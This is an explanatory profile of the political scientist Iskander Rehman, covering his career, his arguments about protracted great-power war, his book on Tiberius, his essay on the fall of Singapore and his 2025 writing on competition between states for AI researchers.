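# Iskander Rehman's career, work on strategy and writing on AI competition

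## Who is Iskander Rehman, and what posts has he held?

Iskander Rehman is a political scientist who studies the history of war and statecraft and how it bears on present-day defence questions. He works at the University of Texas at Austin, where he is an assistant professor in the Clements Center for National Security, and he is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. Before he moved to Texas in 2026, he was a senior political scientist at RAND, a non-profit that researches policy questions, many of them military, for governments and other clients. His newest institutional biography, the Clements Center's *Iskander Rehman*, lists his subjects as applied history, grand strategy and Asian security. He has written two books on strategy and a regular column, and in 2025 he wrote about the competition between states over AI.

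### The main terms

Grand strategy is how a state matches all its means (military, economic, diplomatic) to its long-term ends. It is broader than military strategy, which concerns how to win a given war. A government makes grand strategy when it decides how large a fleet it can afford, which allies to seek and which disputes to put off. The Atlantic Council's profile *Iskander Rehman* also lists net assessment among his interests. Net assessment is the long-run comparison of rival military powers, including their weaknesses.

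Applied history is the study of past cases to inform present policy decisions. The *Applied History Network Newsletter* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, serves more than 600 people at 70 institutions. One of them, Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution, uses history in two ways in his book on the defence of Taiwan. He traces how the present situation came about, since an analyst who doesn't know this "will be flying blind". He also uses analogies, but he thinks no single past case fits the whole Taiwan problem, so he breaks it into parts and looks for a parallel for each.

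It is debatable how much such comparisons can show. A team at the Belfer Center's Russia Matters project checked a claim by Russian officials that Russia wins long wars. The team found that, since the reign of Ivan the Terrible, Russia had won 57% of its wars and 65% of those that lasted longer than the present war in Ukraine. The researchers grant that the comparison may not hold in every case, and an eight-point gap over nearly five centuries is weak evidence for a forecast about one war. The choice of cases also matters. A. Wess Mitchell, who wrote a history of great-power diplomacy, studied only states that were still in their prime and faced a new kind of threat, because he wanted to see diplomacy at its most strategic rather than as a last resort. Other cases might have taught him different lessons. The historian Jill Lepore put the sceptical view bluntly, saying that American history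 "is not a map" when she spoke about the current American presidency.

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. Even a threat of terrible retaliation may fail if a rival thinks it is probably a bluff, so deterrence depends on what the other side believes as well as on the weapons behind the threat. Rehman first encountered this problem in its nuclear form, as a young researcher on Asian navies. He returned to it in later work in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work.

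### Training in political science

All of Rehman's degrees come from the Institute of Political Studies in Paris (Sciences Po). The Carnegie Endowment's *Iskander Rehman* lists a bachelor's degree and a Master of Science in political science, and a research master's degree in comparative politics. The American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC) also lists a PhD in political science, with distinction and a specialisation in Asian studies. None of the degrees is in history, a subject he came to later.

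That specialism was India, the subject of his thesis for the research master's, *India's China strategy in Asia: engagement or counter-containment?* (Rehman, 2007). In it, he considered two options for India, building closer ties with China or pushing back against Chinese attempts to hem it in. Christophe Jaffrelot, a political scientist best known for his work on Indian politics, supervised the thesis.

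Rehman stayed in Paris for his doctorate. When he published a two-part article on relations between France and India in July 2009, the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict's *Iskander Rehman* listed him as a doctoral candidate in the Asia programme of the Centre d'Études et de Recherches Internationales, the international-studies centre of Sciences Po. In 2008 the French Ministry of Defence had awarded him a two-year grant for work on naval affairs in South Asia. According to the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA) in New Delhi, his dissertation was on the Indian Navy and India's maritime strategy.

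Rehman's biographies do not give the final title of his dissertation or the year of his PhD, but they show that he finished the PhD in 2013 at the earliest and before 2018, while working in Washington. The Lowy Institute's *Iskander Rehman* describes him as still a PhD candidate at a Washington think tank that he joined after leaving the Carnegie Endowment in 2013. He had the doctorate by his next post, at the Brookings Institution, which he had left by early 2018.

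### New Delhi and Washington

Rehman's first research posts followed from the subject of his dissertation. He held visiting fellowships in New Delhi at the Observer Research Foundation, a private think tank, and at IDSA, which works mainly on defence with the Indian government's support. His biographies do not date either fellowship, but IDSA's *Iskander Rehman* includes a July 2011 paper on India and China as rising sea powers. In it he examined the practical motives for each country's turn to the sea, then how each government drew on older history to tell a maritime story that supported its new ambition. He was therefore already interested in how governments use the past, even if he did not yet call his work applied history.

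Another of his IDSA papers was about AirSea Battle and its relevance to India. AirSea Battle was a Pentagon concept for using air and naval forces together against an enemy able to keep American forces at a distance. From 2008 to 2011, Rehman also contributed regularly to the BBC World Service on territorial disputes in Asia.

His career then moved from New Delhi to Washington. He held a fellowship at the Transatlantic Academy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation that promotes cooperation between the United States and Europe. From 2012 to 2013 he was a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow in the Nuclear Policy Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. There he studied the consequences of states deploying nuclear weapons at sea in the Indian Ocean, including the effect on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a confrontation feels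 pressure to strike first.

Nuclear weapons at sea can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. Submarines are hard to find, so a state that keeps some of its weapons on them can expect those weapons to survive an attack, which makes its threat to retaliate more believable. But warships from rival navies also meet at close quarters, and a commander may not know whether the vessel he is tracking carries nuclear weapons. The question had practical importance for India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear arms and have fought wars with each other.

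After Carnegie, Rehman became a research fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank that studies defence strategy and budgets. According to War on the Rocks' *Iskander Rehman*, he worked there on American grand strategy, Asian defence and new security problems in the Indo-Pacific. He now had to consider what the United States should do in Asia as well as what India was doing.

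He was next a postdoctoral fellow at Brookings, in its project on international order and strategy. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy for which he writes a column, still lists him at Brookings, although he has changed employer several times since. Other biographies of him may also be out of date.

### The Pell Center and the Rochambeau Dialogue

Rehman then left Washington for the Pell Center for International Relations and Public Policy at Salve Regina University in Newport, Rhode Island, where he was senior fellow for international relations. He was there by early 2018, when the Pell Center's *Rehman on the Indian Ocean in France's Global Defense Strategy* linked his views to a January roundtable on French strategic interests at the Center for Naval Analyses.

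His stated interests changed during the Newport years. A biography from this period in ChinaFile, an online magazine on China, is almost entirely about Asian security: relations between China and India, Australian defence strategy and nuclear weapons at sea. He was writing a book on how Asian countries with a tradition of neutrality were changing their defence postures. His current biography instead lists two books, one about a long war between great powers and the other about the Roman emperor Tiberius. When the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019) took him on as an adjunct senior fellow in March 2019, it described his work at the Pell Center as grand strategy, applied history and Asian security, in that order.

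The adjunct post focused on India. CNAS wanted him for its research on American engagement with the country during the rivalry with China, and Daniel Kliman, who then directed its Asia-Pacific Security Program, called him "a leading expert on India's military". The praise came from a new employer's press release, but Rehman had studied the subject for more than a decade. The appointment has since ended. His publications from that time, listed in CNAS's *Iskander Rehman*, include a report on the balance of power with Kliman and two other colleagues, a joint comment on a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers in Ladakh, and essays on the ancient historians Polybius and Tacitus.

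While at the Pell Center, he founded the Rochambeau Dialogue, a yearly Franco-American meeting on defence. It is named after the comte de Rochambeau, who commanded the French troops that landed at Newport in 1780 and later fought alongside George Washington. The Pell Center planned it as a two-day event on the Salve Regina campus, which Rehman would lead in partnership with the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a French defence think tank. Current and former officials from both countries were to take part. What's Up Newp, a Newport news site, reported that Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, gave $200,000 over two years to support it.

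The meeting was a Track 1.5 dialogue. Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track 1 and talks among private experts Track 2. In Track 1.5 talks, officials and outside specialists can discuss a problem without binding their governments. The format suited Rehman, who had worked on defence questions in both countries. He said such initiatives mattered more "at a time of transatlantic turmoil".

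The dialogue took place every year from 2018 to 2021 and produced a consensus statement. In the Pell Center's *Rochambeau Dialogue Consensus Statement Released*, Rehman called the statement "ambitious and forward-looking" and pointed to two shared concerns, the return of great-power competition and violent instability in several regions. The statement came from his own project, and his comment doesn't show whether either government changed anything because of it.

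### From strategic studies to RAND and Texas

In July 2020 Rehman joined the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, as senior fellow for strategic studies. He worked there on applied history, grand strategy and American defence strategy in Asia. The Rochambeau Dialogue continued in Newport after his move and last met in 2021.

He also held a visiting fellowship at the Henry A. Kissinger Center for Global Affairs, part of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. Engelsberg Ideas' *Iskander Rehman* gives his title as Ax:son Johnson Fellow. That note was written ahead of a 2022 collection, *Classics of Applied History*, for which he was adapting his introduction to Polybius, so he must have held the fellowship by 2022. It is unclear when the fellowship began and ended, or how far it overlapped with his work at the American Foreign Policy Council.

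The dates of his time at RAND are also uncertain. The Atlantic Council puts both the American Foreign Policy Council and the Kissinger Center before RAND. RAND's list of his publications, *Iskander Rehman*, begins with an essay on military history from October 2024 and continues with three pieces from 2025, two of them on AI. He most likely joined between 2021 and October 2024, though he may have joined slightly later, since a research organisation may list an essay that a colleague wrote shortly before arriving.

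Rehman appears to have left RAND between late 2025 and the middle of 2026. His Bluesky profile, *Iskander Rehman*, still listed him as a senior political scientist there around November 2025, though it may already have been out of date. In a June 2026 essay, he no longer named RAND as his affiliation and said he would join the Clements Center in July. The Atlantic Council calls RAND his most recent post and does not mention the Clements Center, which could equally reflect a short gap between the two jobs or a late update.

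The Texas post is the first professorship listed in his biographies. His earlier jobs were fellowships and research positions, mostly at think tanks, which usually produce reports or essays for policymakers. He remains connected to think tanks through the Atlantic Council, where he belongs to the Geostrategy Initiative of the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. At Texas he is writing a book on how France's grand strategy for dealing with Habsburg Spain changed between the late 1500s and the mid-1600s.

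## What does he argue about strategy and great-power war?

Rehman mainly argues that great-power wars usually last much longer than their planners expect, and that governments should prepare for this before the fighting starts. In his early work on nuclear weapons in the Indian Ocean, he studied the narrower question of whether a crisis at sea would turn into a war. His later work is mostly about what happens if deterrence fails and neither side wins quickly.

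### Planning for a long war

*Planning for Protraction* (Rehman, 2023), a short policy book in the International Institute for Strategic Studies' Adelphi series, applies this argument to the United States and China. Rehman expects a war between them to become one of attrition, in which each side tries to wear down the other's forces, economy and will to fight. Greitens (2025), in *Pathways to Protraction*, quotes his view that such a war would "span several interlocking theatres" and directly threaten civilians in the United States.

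This is partly because a country as large and wealthy as China can lose its first battles and still have the factories, recruits and territory to carry on. CNAS (2020) had earlier listed strategic depth, roughly the space and resources a state can lose and still keep fighting, among the historical causes of long wars between great powers.

Wars also last longer when the two sides are evenly matched. In *Polybius, Applied History, and Grand Strategy in an Interstitial Age*, Rehman (2019) discussed Polybius's explanation of why the First Punic War between Rome and Carthage lasted 23 years. Polybius, a Greek historian whom the Romans held as a political detainee in the second century BC, thought the war lasted so long because the two states were equally strong and both still had sound political systems.

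Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes how a war over Taiwan might drag on. If a Chinese landing failed, Xi Jinping would have strong reasons to keep fighting in the hope of exhausting the other side. He has tied unification with Taiwan to his goal of "national rejuvenation" by 2049, so accepting defeat could endanger the regime. China might then turn to a blockade, but that wouldn't guarantee victory either. Both governments would be working from poor information, and each might demand more from a peace settlement as its losses grew.

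Rehman argues that final victory in such a war depends on three factors:

- how effective a state's armed forces are, and how well they adapt
- how strong its economy and society are, and how well they withstand shocks
- how well it manages its alliances and its grand strategy.

In his earlier essay on Polybius, Rehman attributed Rome's victory over Carthage to the same three factors: its military efficiency and capacity for innovation, the institutions and social cohesion that let it survive enormous losses, and an international order that smaller states found less coercive than Carthage's. He concluded from this rivalry that a long struggle between any two powers is likely to become a contest between their domestic systems.

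The factors cover most of what a state does, so a historian who already knows who won can nearly always find one that explains the result. They are more useful to a planner who can measure them beforehand, but that is hard, since few people can say how much hardship a society will bear until it has to.

Rehman's comparison of the two countries treats the nuclear and cyber dimensions as the main differences from earlier long wars. He is more sceptical of China's resilience than many observers are. Rory Medcalf, an Australian security scholar, wrote in an endorsement of the book that Rehman "persuasively argues" that China is less resilient than it looks. Aaron Friedberg of Princeton, another endorser, found Rehman's answer "in certain respects, troubling". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so the praise counts for little, but Medcalf's comment does indicate the direction of Rehman's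 argument.

In *The Fall of Fortress Singapore*, Rehman (2026) says the United States can keep up intense operations against a determined regional enemy. He is less confident about supply, because some officials think replacing certain stocks of advanced munitions could take more than six years. The United States has many partners in Asia but nothing there like NATO's integrated command.

Chinese military writers have given long wars less thought than might be expected. According to Greitens, their standard texts mostly explain why a protracted war is a bad idea and how to avoid one, and a search for the Chinese term for "protracted war" quickly turns up Mao's essay of that name rather than current analysis. This may be changing, as news reports in early 2024 suggested that the war in Ukraine had led China to consider its own readiness for a long conflict.

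Above all, Rehman recommends that the United States and its allies prepare for a protracted war, which could also help prevent one. If Chinese leaders are counting on a quick victory and doubt that their country could endure a long war, visible American preparations make an attack less attractive. The argument depends heavily on his judgement of Chinese resilience. If China could outlast the United States, or if its leaders believed it could, the prospect of a long war would deter them much less.

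Greitens raises the most substantial objection to this way of thinking. She introduces the debate with Rehman's words, then argues that most contributors treat protraction as a single condition, though many different conflicts could become protracted. A war might begin over Taiwan, over the Senkaku islands, which Japan and China both claim, or over Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea. North Korea might take advantage of any of these. The United States would have different partners and forces available in each case, so planning for "a long war" in general could leave it badly prepared for the one it had to fight. Her criticism is compatible with Rehman's claim that a war would probably be long, but it limits how much planners can do with that claim alone.

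Nuclear weapons complicate his argument further. Greitens points out that a government losing a conventional war might use them in a limited way to avoid defeat. She adds that analysts also worry about accidental escalation because China reportedly keeps its conventional and nuclear forces close together. She also quotes the political scientist Joshua Rovner, who sees a "sobering tradeoff" in which steps that reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe may make a long and grueling fight more likely. The ancient and early modern wars that Rehman studies cannot show how that tradeoff would work out.

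### Tiberius and the management of an empire

In *Iron Imperator* (2024), Rehman turned to how a dominant power keeps what it has. The book examines Roman grand strategy under Tiberius, the second emperor, who ruled from AD 14 to 37. Tiberius has a terrible reputation, which Open Letters Review's *Iron Imperator by Iskander Rehman* traces to the Roman biographer Suetonius. The review says this reputation has mostly survived, despite newer accounts by the historians Robin Seager and Barbara Levick.

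Rehman takes the Roman emperor Tiberius seriously as a strategist. In *Iron Imperator*, he examines Tiberius's philosophical and military influences, analyses the main conflicts of his reign and judges how well Roman grand strategy worked, according to the publisher, Bokförlaget Stolpe (2024). In *Tiberius, Reluctant Emperor*, a review of the book, Epstein (2025) writes that Tiberius concentrated on consolidating the empire rather than expanding it. Rome had a recent reason for caution. Powell (2025) opens another review, *Rethinking Rome's "Most Reluctant" Emperor*, with the massacre of three legions in Germania in AD 9. The Romans then tried several times to capture or kill Arminius, the German leader who had planned the attack.

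It is debatable whether this restraint amounted to a grand strategy. Historians have to infer the plan from what Tiberius did, and an emperor may stay within his borders because he has thought carefully about Rome's means and ends or because he is cautious by temperament. Stothard (2024), who wrote the book's preface, thinks the Roman world's strategic problems are relevant today. But in *Did Tiberius have a grand strategy?* he warns that the choice between stressing Tiberius's despotism and stressing his defence of the empire "says more about us than it does about Tiberius".

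Rehman is now writing a book on French strategy towards Habsburg Spain. France was in a less comfortable position, with Spanish possessions on several of its borders. He has also written shorter pieces on the duc de Sully, chief minister to Henry IV of France, and on Vegetius, the late Roman author of a manual on war.

### The fall of Singapore

Rehman's June 2026 essay on the fall of Singapore, part of an ongoing series called "Applied History", shows how he applies lessons from a past war to present policy. Between the world wars, Britain planned to defend its Asian possessions from a naval base on the island. If Japan attacked, the garrison would hold out until the Royal Navy could send a fleet. British planners expected the attack to come from the sea and thought the jungle of the Malayan peninsula would protect the landward side.

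The Japanese came down the Malay Peninsula instead. British and Commonwealth forces in Malaya numbered about 88,000 in December 1941, and the Japanese army that attacked them numbered about 60,000. Singapore surrendered on 15 February 1942, after a 70-day campaign.

The larger army was much worse equipped. Military planners had estimated that Malaya needed about 500 modern aircraft, but it had around 160 serviceable ones, many obsolete. It had 23 outdated light tanks against more than 200 Japanese ones. Many of the defenders had little training for the tropics, whereas their opponents had fought in China and studied jungle warfare. The Japanese could often avoid the jungle because the rubber plantations along the main roads gave them cover to move around British positions.

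The promised fleet had also become less and less likely to arrive in time. British planners put the expected wait, which they called the "period before relief", at 28 to 42 days in the 1920s, 70 days in 1937, 90 in 1939 and 180 at the outbreak of war. A fleet that took 180 days would have reached Singapore about 110 days after the surrender. Britain did send a naval force, but Japanese forces sank its core, the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*, three days into the campaign.

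The first of three lessons Rehman draws from the defeat is that allies need to plan together before a war. Britain repeatedly asked the United States to base some ships at Singapore, but the Americans declined. Staff talks in early 1941 produced general principles but no joint regional command, shared operational plan or common logistics. An Australian naval officer had already warned in 1930 that his country couldn't count on the British fleet, and in 1938 the French army staff predicted that Singapore would be close to collapse once Indochina fell to Japan.

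Rehman wants the United States and its Asian allies to prepare for a war over Taiwan by building shared supply networks, unifying their commands further and reaching a clearer understanding of when each would fight. He sees a July 2025 arrangement as a start. It lets the American, Japanese and Australian navies reload missiles at sea, refuel one another's ships and share maintenance.

He also argues that a power with commitments in several regions must decide in advance what it can spare from each. Churchill put the defence of Britain first, then the Middle East and the Mediterranean, then supplies to the Soviet Union, and resistance to Japan last. By the end of 1941 the Soviet Union had received close to 500 Hurricane fighters and more than 200 American-made fighters supplied through Britain, more aircraft in total than planners had wanted for Malaya. Britain diverted 99 Hurricanes to Singapore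 in January 1942, too late to make much difference.

Rehman compares Britain's situation in 1941 with the American and Israeli war against Iran that began in February 2026. The United States used up advanced munitions and air-defence interceptors so quickly that some American planners privately doubted it could fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan in the near term. It also told several European governments to expect late deliveries of weapons they had ordered, and Japan reportedly heard that about 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles might be delayed. He doesn't claim the two situations are equally bad. Britain was fighting for survival and had its crises forced on it, whereas he says the United States has more room to choose. He warns against entering "exorbitantly costly wars of choice" without first planning across regions.

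His remaining lesson is to think about whole campaigns rather than single battles. He relies on the historian Christopher Bell, who argues that the Singapore plan was workable until Germany, Italy and Japan all became threats at once, and that the fall of France in 1940 then ruined it. British planners had not prepared for the loss of their main ally, or for Japan's occupation of Indochina, which gave it airfields within reach of Malaya. Rehman therefore asks American planners to work through possibilities they would rather ignore, such as Chinese control of Taiwan's deep-water ports, Chinese forces using Russian bases in the northern Pacific, or an anti-American government in the Philippines. This partly meets a request Greitens had made a year earlier.

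Rehman also uses the comparison to show how an attacker might misjudge its opponent. Japan's leaders in 1941 saw real signs of Western weakness but overlooked how much the United States could produce once it mobilised. Rehman thinks Xi could make a similar mistake by noticing America's depleted stocks and ignoring the evidence from the same war that the country is willing to fight.

### How much can one defeat prove?

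Singapore fell for so many reasons that it is hard to say which mattered most. Rehman says that historians have too many explanations for the defeat, and this affects his own argument about aircraft. He writes at one point that a few more squadrons of Hurricanes might have been decisive, but elsewhere that even a large last-minute delivery of equipment would not have made up for the defenders' inexperience and unwieldy command. Both statements could be true if the aircraft had come early enough, but nobody can test this. Rehman defends such counterfactual questions as useful to policymakers, though professional historians often distrust them. Asking them can reveal a choice that planners overlooked, but can't show that it would have worked.

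Independent Singapore drew different lessons from the same event. According to RSIS's *Fall of Singapore 70 Years On* (2012), it concluded that it needed to meet an enemy well forward of its small territory and to have armed forces that could deter attackers without outside help. Rehman, by contrast, emphasises closer cooperation between allies. The readings differ partly because a small state that a distant protector has failed will naturally see the event differently from the protector. The events of 1942 don't by themselves favour either reading.

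Rehman wasn't the first to see the surrender of Singapore as a warning for Washington. *What Singapore Teaches U.S*, a 2012 essay in The Diplomat written with China's rise in mind, had already called it a cautionary tale for a power with a dominant role far from home. The essay appeared 14 years before the Iran war, so the general parallel does not depend on the events that Rehman later linked to it. But this also shows how easily analysts can fit one defeat to the worries of their own time.

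An analyst may also choose the case to suit the conclusion. Two years before the Singapore essay, Rehman had looked for lessons for Taiwan in the German capture of Crete in 1941, a case that War on the Rocks' *Britain's Strange Defeat* (2024) calls "remarkably underexplored". Britain lost the islands of Crete and Singapore within a year of each other. Malta, which Britain held through a long siege in the same war, would be an obvious third case. Comparing the three might show whether joint planning and early reinforcement explain why some islands held out and others fell. Two defeats can't show that, because successful defences may have had the same failings.

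The Iran comparison has a different weakness. The evidence that the United States is short of interceptors comes from 2026, and a planner could act on it without knowing the history of Malaya. Singapore gives planners a reason to look for the problem and shows how badly things can go when a government keeps postponing a choice between regions, which is a modest but defensible use of history.

In his 2019 essay, Rehman adopts Polybius's idea of "pragmatic history", which is written to help people who govern. Polybius wanted historians to study events as a connected whole and to compare their differences as well as their resemblances. Rehman thinks this kind of judgement suits international politics better than quantitative models and simple theories do, because political decisions deal with ambiguous and changing circumstances. On this view, historical training makes policymakers better at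 recognising patterns and less inclined to believe that one cause explains everything.

In *The case for applied history*, Rehman (2020) concedes to critics that analogy can mislead and that nobody should rely on it systematically to make predictions. He mocks writers on the rivalry between the United States and China who keep quoting the same passages of Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War, without having read the rest. He recommends reading more widely and learning the circumstances in which a text was written. He also rejects the idea that only recent or Asian history can explain Asia today. He suggests that the legal manoeuvres of the French and English crowns before the Hundred Years War may be as instructive about Chinese conduct in the South China Sea as China's old tributary system.

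In the same essay he accuses political scientists of picking historical cases after the fact to confirm their theories. By that standard, his Singapore essay is fairly good on detail but weaker on case selection. He reports the arguments in Churchill's favour, presents Bell's defence of the British plan and says where the American position differs. But he does not explain why Singapore is a better guide to Taiwan than an island that held out, or say what evidence would have led him to drop the comparison.

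Ehrhardt (2022), in *Everyman His Own Philosopher of History*, identifies a gap of this kind in applied history as a whole. He considers historical study an invaluable foundation for understanding political problems, and he co-edited the collection for which Rehman adapted his introduction to Polybius. But he argues that practitioners of applied history seldom examine how people gather, arrange and interpret historical facts. Rehman's advice to read widely would give an analyst more cases, but not a method for choosing among them.

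## How did he come to write on AI, and what did he say about talent?

Rehman turned to AI after more than fifteen years of work on navies, Asian security and the history of strategy. In January 2025, while at RAND, he wrote *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, an essay for War on the Rocks about how states compete for the people who build AI. He argued that these people would matter more than chips or models in the race to artificial general intelligence.

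### Strategists in AI research at RAND

RAND had started to bring more strategists into its AI research about a year earlier. In an interview that RAND (2026) released in June, the political scientist Michael Mazarr said he and several colleagues had moved into the field "two and a half years ago or so". They came from national security and international relations, and RAND wanted them to add a strategic view to the technical research.

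Mazarr is a good example. He was a professor at the National War College and a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era*. He admits that he still can't explain important aspects of large language models. His work on AI is about the choices open to governments. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing AI strategies and describes six basic types that the United States could learn from.

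Mazarr did not name the colleagues who moved with him, and Rehman's biographies do not mention such a move. Rehman may well have been one of them, since he had the right background and worked with Mazarr on at least one AI project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. None of this shows how he came to write about AI.

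RAND's list of his publications also includes *Making Sense of the AI Revolution* (2025).

Later in 2025 he worked on AI and nuclear weapons, and in September he gave talks on the subject in Brussels. On 21 October he wrote on Bluesky that RAND had let him go in a round of staff cuts. Three weeks later the Modern War Institute at West Point published the results of this research as *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?* (Rehman, 2025), which opens with the question of whether superintelligence might change world affairs as deeply as the atomic bomb had. His Bluesky profile at the time did not list AI among his fields.

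### How much do a few people matter?

In the January essay, Rehman accepts that computing clusters, export controls on chips and large language models will be critical, but he calls the management of talent "far more consequential". His evidence is mostly historical. Under Operation Paperclip, a secret programme that began in 1945, the United States brought over more than 1,600 of Nazi Germany's most accomplished technologists. They played a leading part in American rocketry and also worked on chemical and biological weapons. In a single operation, Soviet troops put about 3,000 German scientists, engineers and technicians, along with their families, on trains heading east. Hundreds of Germans later worked on the Soviet nuclear programme at a secret site in Georgia.

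Both governments clearly thought these people were worth a great deal of trouble, but that doesn't show that talent mattered more than money, materials or good organisation, which both superpowers also had to supply. One of Rehman's own examples is evidence against that idea. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel prizewinner in physics, on its wartime nuclear programme and still didn't come close to building a bomb. Rehman attributes this to "bureaucratic pathologies" as well as scientific shortcomings.

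Mazarr has a broader objection. In his RAND interview he said that French scientists did as much as British ones to advance many industrial-era inventions, but Britain led the Industrial Revolution. He credits British society, which had more private capital, was friendlier to entrepreneurs and had networks of engineers who experimented with new techniques. He also lists seven qualities that make a society competitive, drawn from earlier RAND research for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. One is how many people get the chance to use their abilities, so he does include talent, but as something a healthy society produces and uses.

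Rehman's books are closer to this view than his AI essay is. He had concluded from Rome and Carthage that a long rivalry becomes a contest between domestic systems. The two positions are compatible if the race to AGI is short. In a race of a few years, a country has to work with the society it has, and hiring or losing a few exceptional researchers could matter a lot. Over several decades, the qualities Mazarr describes would have time to take effect. Rehman doesn't say how long he expects the race to last, though he dismisses school reform as too slow to help in the short or medium term.

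### Where AI researchers train and where they work

Rehman cites an estimate that Chinese universities train about 50% of the world's top AI researchers and American universities about 18%. He also expected China to be producing twice as many STEM doctorates as the United States by 2026.

These figures are about where people study, but American companies and universities have long hired people who studied elsewhere. According to the essay, about 42% of doctoral students in science and engineering at American universities are foreign-born, as is about 69% of Silicon Valley's tech workforce, with 26% coming from India and 16% from China. A country can train fewer researchers than its rival and still employ more of the best ones, as long as researchers keep moving there.

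Rehman worries that AI scientists are moving less. He writes that many who trained in China now stay there, and that the Chinese government offers large bonuses and research grants to those who return from abroad. He gives no figures for how many have stayed or returned, although he bases his case for urgency more on this trend than on the 50% and 18% figures.

Later assessments also find that the United States is short of AI talent. Myers (2026), in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, reports that several forecasters place the country behind both India and China in AI talent, although it leads in computing power and commercial support. Yet India is behind the United States in building advanced AI, which counts against the view that the size of the talent pool decides the race.

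Part of the difficulty is deciding whom to count. Diplomatic Courier, an international affairs magazine, reports that only 10% of the American AI workforce has the advanced knowledge of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) needed to build sophisticated systems. The share is 27% in South Korea, 23% in Israel and 20% in Japan. Because the American workforce is much larger, its 10% may still be more people than South Korea's 27%. The magazine suggests that older AI industries have a larger share of jobs in business and in applying existing systems.

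This helps Rehman in one respect, since his historical cases are about exceptional individuals, whom a ranking by headcount captures poorly. But it also makes his national percentages weak evidence for his own claim. And the more research AI systems do themselves, the less a country's prospects can be judged by counting its human researchers.

### Green cards and vetting

Rehman's main example in arguing for welcoming foreign scientists is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology. Qian served on the American government's Scientific Advisory Board and went to Germany to interrogate leading Nazi scientists. During the Red Scare his accusers wrongly called him a spy, and in 1955 the United States expelled him. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy, called the expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to found communist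 China's missile and space programmes.

To avoid repeating the mistake, Rehman wants the United States to give a green card (permanent residence) to every foreign student who completes a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that reported in 2021, had already recommended this. He thinks the United States shouldn't stop at milder proposals, such as exempting people with these doctorates from the annual limits on green cards or creating a visa for founders of new companies. He would also expand the Fulbright programme, which brings about 4,000 foreign students to the United States, and find sponsors for students whose families can't afford to send them.

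A rule for doctoral graduates would leave out many of the people AI companies hire. Myers reports that international students earned more than half of the AI-related master's degrees in the United States, and warns that traditional degrees may not teach the skills frontier labs need. The rule would also cover doctorates in fields with little connection to AI. But officials could apply it easily, because they wouldn't have to judge who is talented.

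Rehman hoped for a bipartisan compromise on immigration, but he knew the politics were difficult and noted that a recent congressional report on AI had avoided the subject. By late 2025 there was little sign of the change he wanted. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, argued that foreign-born researchers were behind the American lead in AI and that the administration had not made them a priority. At a July event called "Winning the AI Race", someone asked the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios about the administration's approach to recruiting the best AI talent, and Kraus writes that Kratsios largely avoided the question. In 2026 Myers added that immigration restrictions were shrinking the pool of talent available to American employers and universities, and that the uncertainty might put off top researchers.

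If fewer AI researchers moved to the United States, more would not necessarily go to China. In *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?*, a study for the Boston Consulting Group, Lang, Zhukov and colleagues (2025) expect that even a modest fall in the American inflow could greatly benefit the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and some Gulf states. Most of these are American allies or partners. Rehman treats the contest as one between the United States and its adversaries, so he says little about researchers who go to a friendly third country. Their move would hurt American companies to some extent, but it would harm American security much less than a move to China.

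His proposals on security are harder to reconcile with the lesson he takes from Qian. He says that no AI scientist born in China or Russia should remain in the United States, or work for the government or on related contracts, without a "draconian" process of naturalisation and security clearance. He defends this by pointing to industrial espionage and to the pressure that both governments put on emigrants through their relatives. He also insists on legal limits and rejects blanket racial profiling. But a test based on birthplace would catch many people who have done nothing suspicious, and some of them would choose to work in another country. The United States lost the Chinese-born Qian through excessive suspicion, and Rehman doesn't explain how a harsh process would avoid the same error.

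### A ban on working for Chinese companies

Rehman also wants to stop Chinese companies from hiring away experts at firms such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. He compares American engineers who take these jobs to former Western fighter pilots who train the Chinese air force, and thinks they deserve similar public disapproval. He names ByteDance, Alibaba and Meituan as employers to avoid, because he believes working for them supports China's policy of combining civilian and military technology. He says a future president might need to forbid American citizens to work for any Chinese AI company, and that he would favour such a ban.

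His best argument is about consistency. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and limits American investment in Chinese companies. Those controls lose some of their value if an engineer can leave a leading lab and explain to a Chinese competitor how to train a better model. One well-placed person might bring knowledge that the competitor would otherwise need months of costly experiments to acquire.

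However, a ban that applied only to citizens would miss many of the relevant people. A large part of Silicon Valley's workforce is foreign-born, and Chinese nationals, whom a Chinese company could probably recruit most easily, would be free to leave. The ban could also discourage foreign researchers from becoming citizens, which Rehman wants them to do, because they would then have fewer possible employers. It would also be hard to define a Chinese AI company. ByteDance and Alibaba are huge consumer businesses, and an engineer who improves video recommendations is doing very different work from a pilot who teaches combat tactics.

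The more serious risk is that China could retaliate by forbidding its own citizens to work for American AI companies. By Rehman's figures, people from China make up 16% of Silicon Valley's tech workforce, so the United States would probably lose far more from a mutual ban than it gained. A narrower rule, covering people with access to a lab's most sensitive methods for a limited time after they leave, would address the main danger with less harm.

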